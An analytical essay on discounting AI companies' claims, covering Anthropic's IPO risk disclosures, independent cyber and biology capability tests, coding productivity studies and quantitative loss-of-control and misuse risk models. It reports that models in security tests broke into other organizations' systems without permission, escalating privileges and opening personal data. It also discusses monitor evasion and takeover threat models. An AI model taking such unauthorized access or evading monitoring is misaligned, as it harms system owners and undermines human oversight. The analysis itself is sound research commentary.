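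These experiments show that a frightening message can help a seller, but the risks in them were small and fell mainly on the person choosing. Someone who watches a violent film because of its warning label might feel differently about a product that could kill her neighbors.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic lobbies for rules that would suit it and burden its rivals. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, calls its lobbying the most aggressive regulatory capture he has seen. Anthropic has a motive, since makers of free or cheap open models are taking business from it. But Musk, who is also a rival, and Hinton, who isn't, want AI slowed down too, so wanting rules is weak evidence of wanting an advantage over rivals.

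Gurley has also suggested a less calculating motive. In NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors*, he and the investor Jason Calacanis say that Anthropic's leaders believe they are creating a superior species, and Calacanis says they have "delusions of grandeur". Such delusions would explain why Amodei ignored his shareholders. They would also make the warnings unreliable, and his sacrifices wouldn't reveal this, because a man who overrates his own importance will make sacrifices sincerely.

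### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's share sale was the best chance so far to see what the company would say about extinction when money and the law were both involved. Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it must file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The State of AI argued in September that extinction had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to talk about, and that the S-1 would be different because the company's officers and directors would have to sign it.

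In its IPO filing, published on October 26, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the organization share this concern, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section on risks is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's filing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common, though no earlier company seems to have listed the end of humanity (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

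Signing the document didn't make that warning risky to give. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. A company gets into trouble for leaving out a risk that later hurts investors, and has little to fear from listing one that never happens. A careful lawyer would therefore have included the warning whether the chance was 20 percent or one in a million, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* compares such a warning to a free option, because the company looks principled if it does well and can say that it stuck to its principles if it does badly.

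Warning the public about its own models may expose a developer to some legal risk. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a group of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. The developers' years of public warnings could help the plaintiffs prove that they knew of the danger.

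The specific disclosures in the S-1 are better evidence than the general warning. Anthropic reported that four of its models had accessed other organizations' real systems without permission during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Those organizations can check this account, and a false one would expose the company to lawsuits, so it resembles the facts in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Anthropic also said it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks. Outsiders can't check that claim as easily, and it is the one the company would most like them to believe.

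The tone of Anthropic's IPO filing counts against the theory that its warnings are marketing. The blogger Zvi read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. He found that it mentioned extinction only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem, and played down how much it would pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote very little about the risks to everyone else. Lawyers write cautiously for any client, but if Anthropic's leaders thought fear attracted shareholders, a document meant to attract them would probably contain more of it.

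Professional investors weren't frightened by the warnings, according to *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026). Asked whether investors care about the apocalypse, the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma said "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help, since governments and companies would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. The investor Paul Kedrosky saw a risk that the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company. Mark Malek of Siebert worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value.

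Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The September warnings came during this period, but so did the news that quarterly growth had slowed from 145 percent to 45 percent, which is a more ordinary reason for a lower price. On November 18 Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. That Friday they fell 8.5 percent, which Business Standard attributes to worries about spending on AI. The Nasdaq 100 had already lost 14 percent in a month.

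These prices don't show what investors think about extinction. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that buying makes sense either way, because the shares may pay off if the fears are overblown, and nothing will matter if they are right. So an investor who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent might pay about as much as one who puts it at zero.

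On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. As Zvi reads the S-1, the company agrees to let in outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Earlier in the year, it had dropped its promise to hold back any model whose safeguards weren't ready, saying it could hardly restrain itself alone while competitors sped up.

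An industry-wide slowdown would cost Anthropic very little, Hindustan Times argues, because its models are already good enough for most of its business customers, and it might gain if the makers of cheaper open models had to slow down too. Slowing down alone would be expensive, because more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Keeping a finished model off the market for six months while OpenAI and Google sold theirs would be very hard to explain as advertising.

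## How company claims of dangerous capability fared under independent testing

Anthropic once held back a finished model, Mythos Preview, for two months. It announced the model on April 7, 2026. Readers who suspected a publicity stunt could wait for outsiders to test whether the model did what the company said, instead of guessing at Anthropic's motives.

Independent tests show how much readers should discount a company's capability claims. If a company says its model solves 80 problems out of 100 and outsiders find that it solves 60, readers should discount the claim by a quarter. If outsiders also find 80, the right discount is zero. If they find 90, the company has understated its model's ability and the right discount is negative, so a reader who automatically lowers the claim makes her estimate worse.

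### Two models held back as too dangerous

Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in a few weeks. It said many were critical and that the flaws affected every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic then started Project Glasswing, which gave outside organizations the model so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

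Critics had a precedent in GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 as too dangerous. No major developer had withheld a model for that reason since, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company published a small version in February 2019, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

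GPT-2 is a better example of a bad forecast than of an exaggerated capability claim. The model did write the samples OpenAI published, and readers could see how good they were. OpenAI was wrong, or at least early, in predicting that people would misuse the model. The case is therefore a reason to discount companies' predictions of misuse, but it is weaker evidence about whether their test results are true. It is also a single case, and the slow release may have prevented some misuse.

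*Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat every model release and its accompanying documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors. Its example is a write-up of Mythos that repeated Anthropic's figures with almost no analysis. It grants that not everything in such documents is false.

The resemblance to GPT-2 grew in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its head of product management for research told Fortune (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026) that the company was now more confident in its guardrails. But the public did not get the hacking skills, because when a user asks about high-risk areas of cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 blocks its answer and in most cases the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead. So the release doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped believing in the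 danger, or that the danger was real.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that comes with virtually every operating system. In his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he reported what Mythos had found in his code and stressed that "vulnerability" was singular. He called the launch of Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

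Mythos analyzed about 176,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Found 1 Real Bug in curl's 176K Lines*. Three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg accepted one of the other two as a security flaw and rated it minor. According to the same article, the model also found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

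SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the industry attributed the result more to curl's unusually strong security than to Mythos's limits. Either a weak tool or a strong one might find only one flaw in code that has been checked so thoroughly. Stenberg's result is evidence against the idea that Mythos finds critical flaws wherever it looks, and the four false alarms matter to anyone who has to read its reports. The result is much weaker evidence about how the model would perform against an ordinary company's neglected software. Measuring that requires a target whose weaknesses the tester already knows.

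### Attacks on simulated companies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested leading models since 2023. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI began with existing short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

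AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office network and never finished.

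AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once given access to their networks. The simulated company had no security staff, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The significance of 3 successes in 10 attempts depends on how a real company would respond to a failed attack. If an attacker can fail without consequence and the attempts are independent, ten attempts with a 30 percent success rate give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts a security team that shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 percent.

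In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six between versions could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the first success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. An estimate of Mythos's ability based on AISI's April result would have been too low within weeks, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

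AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports these results, also estimates how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. The institute measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted.

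These estimates are rough because human experts have been timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. But the known bias makes the models look less capable than they are. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, while its network simulations allow up to 100 million. Without the 2.5 million limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time.

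### Marcus on the panic

The research nonprofit METR publishes a similar graph for software tasks, and in May it reported that Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person 16 hours. People on social media reacted with alarm, and Gary Marcus replied with an essay. clawdbytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) summarizes his essay.

According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, Marcus mainly objects that METR sets a low bar by counting a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. He adds that some of the improvement may come from connecting models to conventional software tools rather than from better models, and that short programming tasks are a poor guide to general ability.

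Marcus is right that succeeding half the time isn't good enough for work such as accounting. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks that models can complete, but it doesn't seem to slow the growth in their length. In November, AISI found the same doubling time whether it required 50 or 80 percent success, and it calculates that METR's own data at 80 percent give a doubling every 4.2 months. The point about tools is relevant to whether language models will ever lead to general intelligence, but a model that breaks into a network with the help of conventional software has still broken in. Marcus's objection about generality is a good reason not to read METR's graph as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but it doesn't change the estimate of hacking ability.

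### A network with no planted way in

The strongest reason to discount the spring results was that AISI's simulated companies were easy targets, as AISI itself said. It spent five months building a harder target, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

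AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the test network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also carried out original security research during the runs, which AISI had not seen before. The speed of progress surprised AISI, which called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

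The test still had no human defenders, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that his agency urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

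AISI depends on the companies for early access to models, but it has no product to sell, and it set the tests itself. Independent testing therefore gives no reason for a general discount on company claims about hacking. It doesn't show how the models would fare against alert defenders, and the July break-in at Hugging Face shows only that real networks are sometimes vulnerable too.

### Novices in a laboratory

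Companies have also warned that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 partly because the company's own trials had found that Claude gave novices notable uplift in acquiring such weapons. The paper adds that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

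Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, done entirely on computers. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of biological experiments difficult questions and design problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

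*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help carries over to physical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4. Over eight weeks, each person could spend 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

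Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference far too small to mean anything. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, though this could also be chance. People with AI got further through almost every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

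Participants who used AI came to see it as less helpful, while those who weren't allowed to use it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

The trial was too small to rule out a dangerous amount of help. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group would succeed, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, partly funded the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the result contradicts its members' more alarming claims.

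In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND to re-examine the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the problem was the hands-on lab work.

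But Rodriguez and colleagues found in the notebooks that many people had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on step was 41 percent rather than 21. The 29 were probably more careful than the others, so 41 percent may be too high for novices in general. Still, bad advice from the models caused part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

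So in mid-2025 it was right to discount claims of biological uplift heavily. The discount should probably be smaller now, but how much smaller is hard to say, because better advice doesn't improve anyone's manual skill in the lab. In September 2026 the company Gamow Labs tested whether current models can decide which experiment to run next, using 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) report in *LabBench* that GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The criteria come from what the original laboratory decided, so a model might lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The models did much better with a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have the knowledge without knowing when to use it, and a novice would struggle to supply that hint.

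A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT similarly found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory work, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Google sells AI to scientists, so it has little to gain from reporting this.

### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic publishes a figure for how much of its own AI research Claude "leads", but says it has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. A reader who saw only the figure could take it as a sign that AI is close to improving itself without people, the development that Hubinger and Coxon fear.

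Both statements can be true. Suppose a research project takes ten days, including four of coding. If Claude takes over the coding and does it instantly, it has led 40 percent of the work, but the project still takes six days. Anthropic would finish such projects 1.67 times as fast. To double its pace this way, it would have to hand Claude tasks that took half of the original time and lose no time checking the results.

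Outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic rates its internal work, but they could examine one discovery the company described in the same terms. In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced the "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. Anthropic's biologists had asked for interesting new examples of a certain kind of enzyme, and 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours. The agents picked 3,500 candidates, and Anthropic narrowed these to the best 20. The company said an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this.

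Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that some outside scientists called the finding early and incremental. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic does not yet know what the DNA sequences do, and no journal has reviewed the work. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own press release. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, then said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively for that research.

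The search is impressive, and nobody seems to dispute it. But the word "discovery" overstates the result, and "led" may overstate the AI's role, since people chose the question and still have to find out what the enzymes do. The right correction is downward, though one case can't show by how much. This case also concerns biology, and research on AI may suit AI better, because a program can test a new training method without lab work.

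### Code written and software released

Software is the easiest field in which to check AI companies' claims of usefulness against what reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

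Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but released only 1.3 times as many finished versions of their software. A company could truthfully advertise any of these numbers, but the first would lead customers to expect much more than the last.

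Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to people still having to review the code, decide whether to include it and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. Zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes, so at 0.25 more code adds little without more reviewing.

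New apps have become more common in four big app marketplaces since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. This could mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people haven't found them yet.

The study by Demirer and colleagues is observational, and developers who adopt AI may already have been about to start something big. To guard against this, they matched people on previous activity and ran the same analysis on ordinary coding tools. They can't see most software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. They cite one randomized trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent slower, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 percent. An earlier study estimated that AI had raised coding output by only 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, with all of the gain among experienced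 programmers, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

Claims about how much code AI writes therefore need a large discount when used to estimate how much useful software results. This doesn't mean that the models write bad code. An attacker, for instance, doesn't need a colleague to review his program or customers to download it.

### The discount by field

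| Field | Claim | Independent finding | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | Mythos Preview's hacking skills are too dangerous for general release | AISI: 3 of 10 simulated attacks completed in April, 6 of 10 in May; newer OpenAI models broke into a hardened network in every completed run | None for undefended networks; upward for anyone still relying on the April result |
| Finding software flaws | Thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser | SecurityWeek: one minor flaw in curl | Downward for well-checked code; unclear for the rest |
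| Misuse of generated text | GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full | No comparable test; OpenAI released it within the year and reported no strong evidence of misuse | Downward for the forecast of harm, not for the model's ability |
| Helping novices in a laboratory | Claude gives novices notable uplift | Hong and colleagues: no significant gain; about 1.4-fold in a pooled estimate | Large and downward for 2025 models; probably smaller for 2026 models |
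| Scientific research | Claude led a discovery | Scripps News: outside scientists call it preliminary, and another researcher says he had already found it | Downward, by an unknown amount |
| Producing software | Developers write many times more code | Demirer and colleagues: 30 percent more releases and no rise in use of new apps | Large and downward |

The discount on company claims is close to zero where a computer can check immediately whether an attempt worked and trying again is easy. Breaking into a network is an example, because it is clear whether the model got in. The discount is large where success also requires manual skill, a good choice of question or other people's time. This pattern is based on half a dozen comparisons. Hacking claims might also need a large discount when defenders are alert, because they would make failed attempts harder to repeat.

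For hacking, the discount can even be negative, because AISI's token limits hold down scores in its shorter tests and models have improved faster than the testers expected. Someone who read in April that Mythos Preview could beat only weakly defended networks, and concluded that properly secured ones were safe for a few years, would have been wrong by December. Hong and colleagues' trial is still the best evidence about novices in a laboratory, but it tested older models, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss a claim about a model from late 2026.

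## How a lower capability estimate changes each kind of risk estimate

A reader who decides that AI companies overstate their systems' capabilities by a quarter can't simply cut every risk estimate by a quarter. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, while people who decide about safety need the output, which is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A system that is less capable than advertised is usually safer, but it can be more dangerous when people rely on the advertised capability, as when a driver pulls out to overtake a truck in a car with less power than its brochure claims.

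Risk analysts generally multiply how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm it then does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt this practice to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Capability affects different factors in the calculation for loss of control, misuse and malfunction, so the same reduction in estimated capability can halve one risk estimate and quadruple another.

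### Loss of control by a given date

The simplest formula for loss of control has two factors:

chance of catastrophe by a date = chance that people build capable enough systems by then × chance of catastrophe if they do

With invented values of 0.6 for the first factor and 0.1 for the second, the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. Someone who thinks the companies are overselling their progress might halve the first factor to 0.3, which would lower the chance to 3 percent.

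In practice, a discount is more likely to postpone a date than to halve a probability, and the effect of a delay on a risk estimate depends heavily on the period the estimate covers. Suppose a forecaster expected capable systems to arrive between 2031 and 2050, with each year equally likely. The chance of their arriving by the end of 2036 was 30 percent. If she now expects everything to happen ten years later, that chance drops to zero, but the chance of their arriving by 2070 is still 100 percent. The delay therefore reduces a ten-year risk estimate like Hubinger's to zero and leaves an estimate for 2070 unchanged.

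### Carlsmith's six premises

One well-known published estimate does run to 2070. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), who worked on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He had in mind systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve. He split the route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

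1. By 2070 people will be able to build such systems and afford to do so: 65 percent.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total: 65 percent.
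5. This will go far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently: 40 percent.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

A capability discount mainly affects the first premise. If the reader halves its probability, the product falls to 2.6 percent. But Carlsmith based his 65 percent on his own forecast, research at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. His evidence did not include anything that Anthropic or OpenAI claimed in 2026, so distrusting those claims is a reason not to raise the 65 percent, and hardly a reason to lower it.

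The fifth premise also depends on capability, because people could probably contain a system only slightly more capable than themselves. If she also cut that premise's probability from 40 to 30 percent, the product would fall to 1.9 percent.

Dividing Carlsmith's product by the probability of his first premise gives about 8 percent, the chance of catastrophe if people become able to build such systems. Doubts about when people will be able to build them can't lower this number by themselves. Carlsmith says his estimate would be higher for a later date, or for a world that already had sufficiently advanced systems.

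He also asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he assigned low and high values to the premises, the resulting estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. Halving 5 percent is a small change compared with these ranges.

Carlsmith worries that multiplying the probabilities of many premises could distort the result. Someone reluctant to give any premise more than 80 percent would get at most 51 percent from three premises and 26 percent from six, even if both lists describe the same future. He therefore rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admits he had become used to thinking in six.

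*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that the report's framing pushes readers towards low estimates. Eli thinks the report should ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how they might avoid catastrophe. Listing many things that must all go wrong makes disaster look improbable, just as listing many things that must all go right would make survival look improbable.

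Carlsmith and Eli disagree about how dangerous such systems would be, but their disagreement hardly affects the discount. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if capable systems arrive. With the invented 0.6 chance that they arrive, his overall estimate would be 48 percent, and halving the 0.6 would lower it to 24 percent. He would still be far more worried than Carlsmith, but his estimate would fall by the same proportion.

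Some loss-of-control formulas include capability in more than one factor. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes scoring models on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and evading monitoring, then multiplying the three scores. Discounting the score for capability to do harm by 20 percent lowers the result by 20 percent. But evading monitoring is also a capability, and if companies exaggerate it just as much, the result falls by 36 percent, since 0.8 times 0.8 is 0.64. The score ranks models and isn't a probability, so a score 36 percent lower doesn't mean a catastrophe is 36 percent less likely.

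### Whether delay makes the danger smaller

The drop from 6 percent to 3 percent assumes that the second factor stays at 0.1 when capable systems arrive later, but it could rise or fall.

Extra time helps if people learn from failures. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that systems will misbehave in increasingly serious ways, for example by stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, while people can still contain them. The worst incidents could lead to product recalls, laws and international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a significant reduction in nuclear power in countries like the United States.

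*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how extra time reduces the risk of catastrophe, though its most important numbers are assumptions. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if laboratories go through the final, fastest phase of AI progress at full speed, and 40 percent if they first pause for 12 months. In a version where that phase would last 36 months at full speed, laboratories that coordinate extend it to 84 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4 percent. But those laboratories slow down on purpose. If AI is simply harder to build than the companies say, laboratories will keep racing at a lower speed and may not use the extra years for safety.

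Slower progress can also add risk, because people may use the same model for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the risk of having a model in the world, which adds up for as long as people use it, from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. It expresses risk as a hazard, the chance each month that catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. At a steady hazard of 0.01 a month, the total after twelve months is 0.12, which gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−total)). If progress stalls and people use the same model for three years, the total is 0.36 and the chance is about 30 percent. Less capable models should have a lower hazard, however, so this matters mostly if AI stalls at a level that is already dangerous.

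Another problem is that computers keep improving while people wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an international pause in AI development. In the model, a side that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only about 5.7 months after both sides have kept to it for two years. Something similar could happen without an agreement. If language models turn out to be a dead end and somebody finds a better method in 2045, companies could immediately run it on all the hardware they had built by then, and its abilities might grow very fast. Carlsmith expects faster growth to be more dangerous, because people would have less time to learn from failures and correct them.

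If delay cuts the second factor from 0.1 to 0.05, the 3 percent estimate falls to 1.5 percent. If delay instead doubles the second factor to 0.2, the estimate is 0.3 times 0.2, or 6 percent, the same as before the discount. A delay caused by a shortage of chips or money would probably lower the second factor, because the hardware would not pile up. A delay caused by a missing idea could raise it. The risk estimate therefore depends partly on why someone expects AI to disappoint.

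### Misuse and the risk that was already there

People attacked computers and tried to make biological weapons long before language models existed, so a misuse estimate starts from what they would do without AI:

misuse risk = baseline + uplift

Suppose criminals would cause 10 serious incidents a year without AI, and a reader estimates that AI adds another 10. If she halves her estimate of what AI adds, the total falls from 20 to 15, or by a quarter. If she had started with an estimate of 4 added incidents, halving it would lower the total from 14 to 12, or by a seventh. If she decides that AI doesn't help criminals at all, the total is still 10.

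The uplift can shrink by more than the discount, because the increases at each step of a criminal operation multiply. For example, AI might raise the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack by 20 percent each. The risk would then be 1.2⁴, or 2.07 times the baseline. If AI raises each by only 10 percent, the risk is 1.46 times the baseline. Halving the increase at each step therefore cuts the uplift by more than half, from 107 percent to 46 percent.

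Some parts of a risk estimate don't depend on capability. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. A reader who doubts a company's claims should lower the first number. The second depends more on how many people want to do harm and how well safeguards block them, so she needs other evidence to estimate it.

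### Cybercrime at three levels of AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which SaferAI published in December 2025, estimates the yearly damage from each of nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to a leading state's theft of weapons designs. It does so for three levels of AI: no useful AI, the best AI of autumn 2025, and a future AI that reliably does even the hardest tasks in two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The best 2025 systems could do about 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5 percent of those in BountyBench.

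The risk estimate is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. An attack is split into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into the network or stealing files, and its chance of success is based on the assumption that the attacker must succeed at every step. The starting figures came mainly from security companies, government agencies and past cases.

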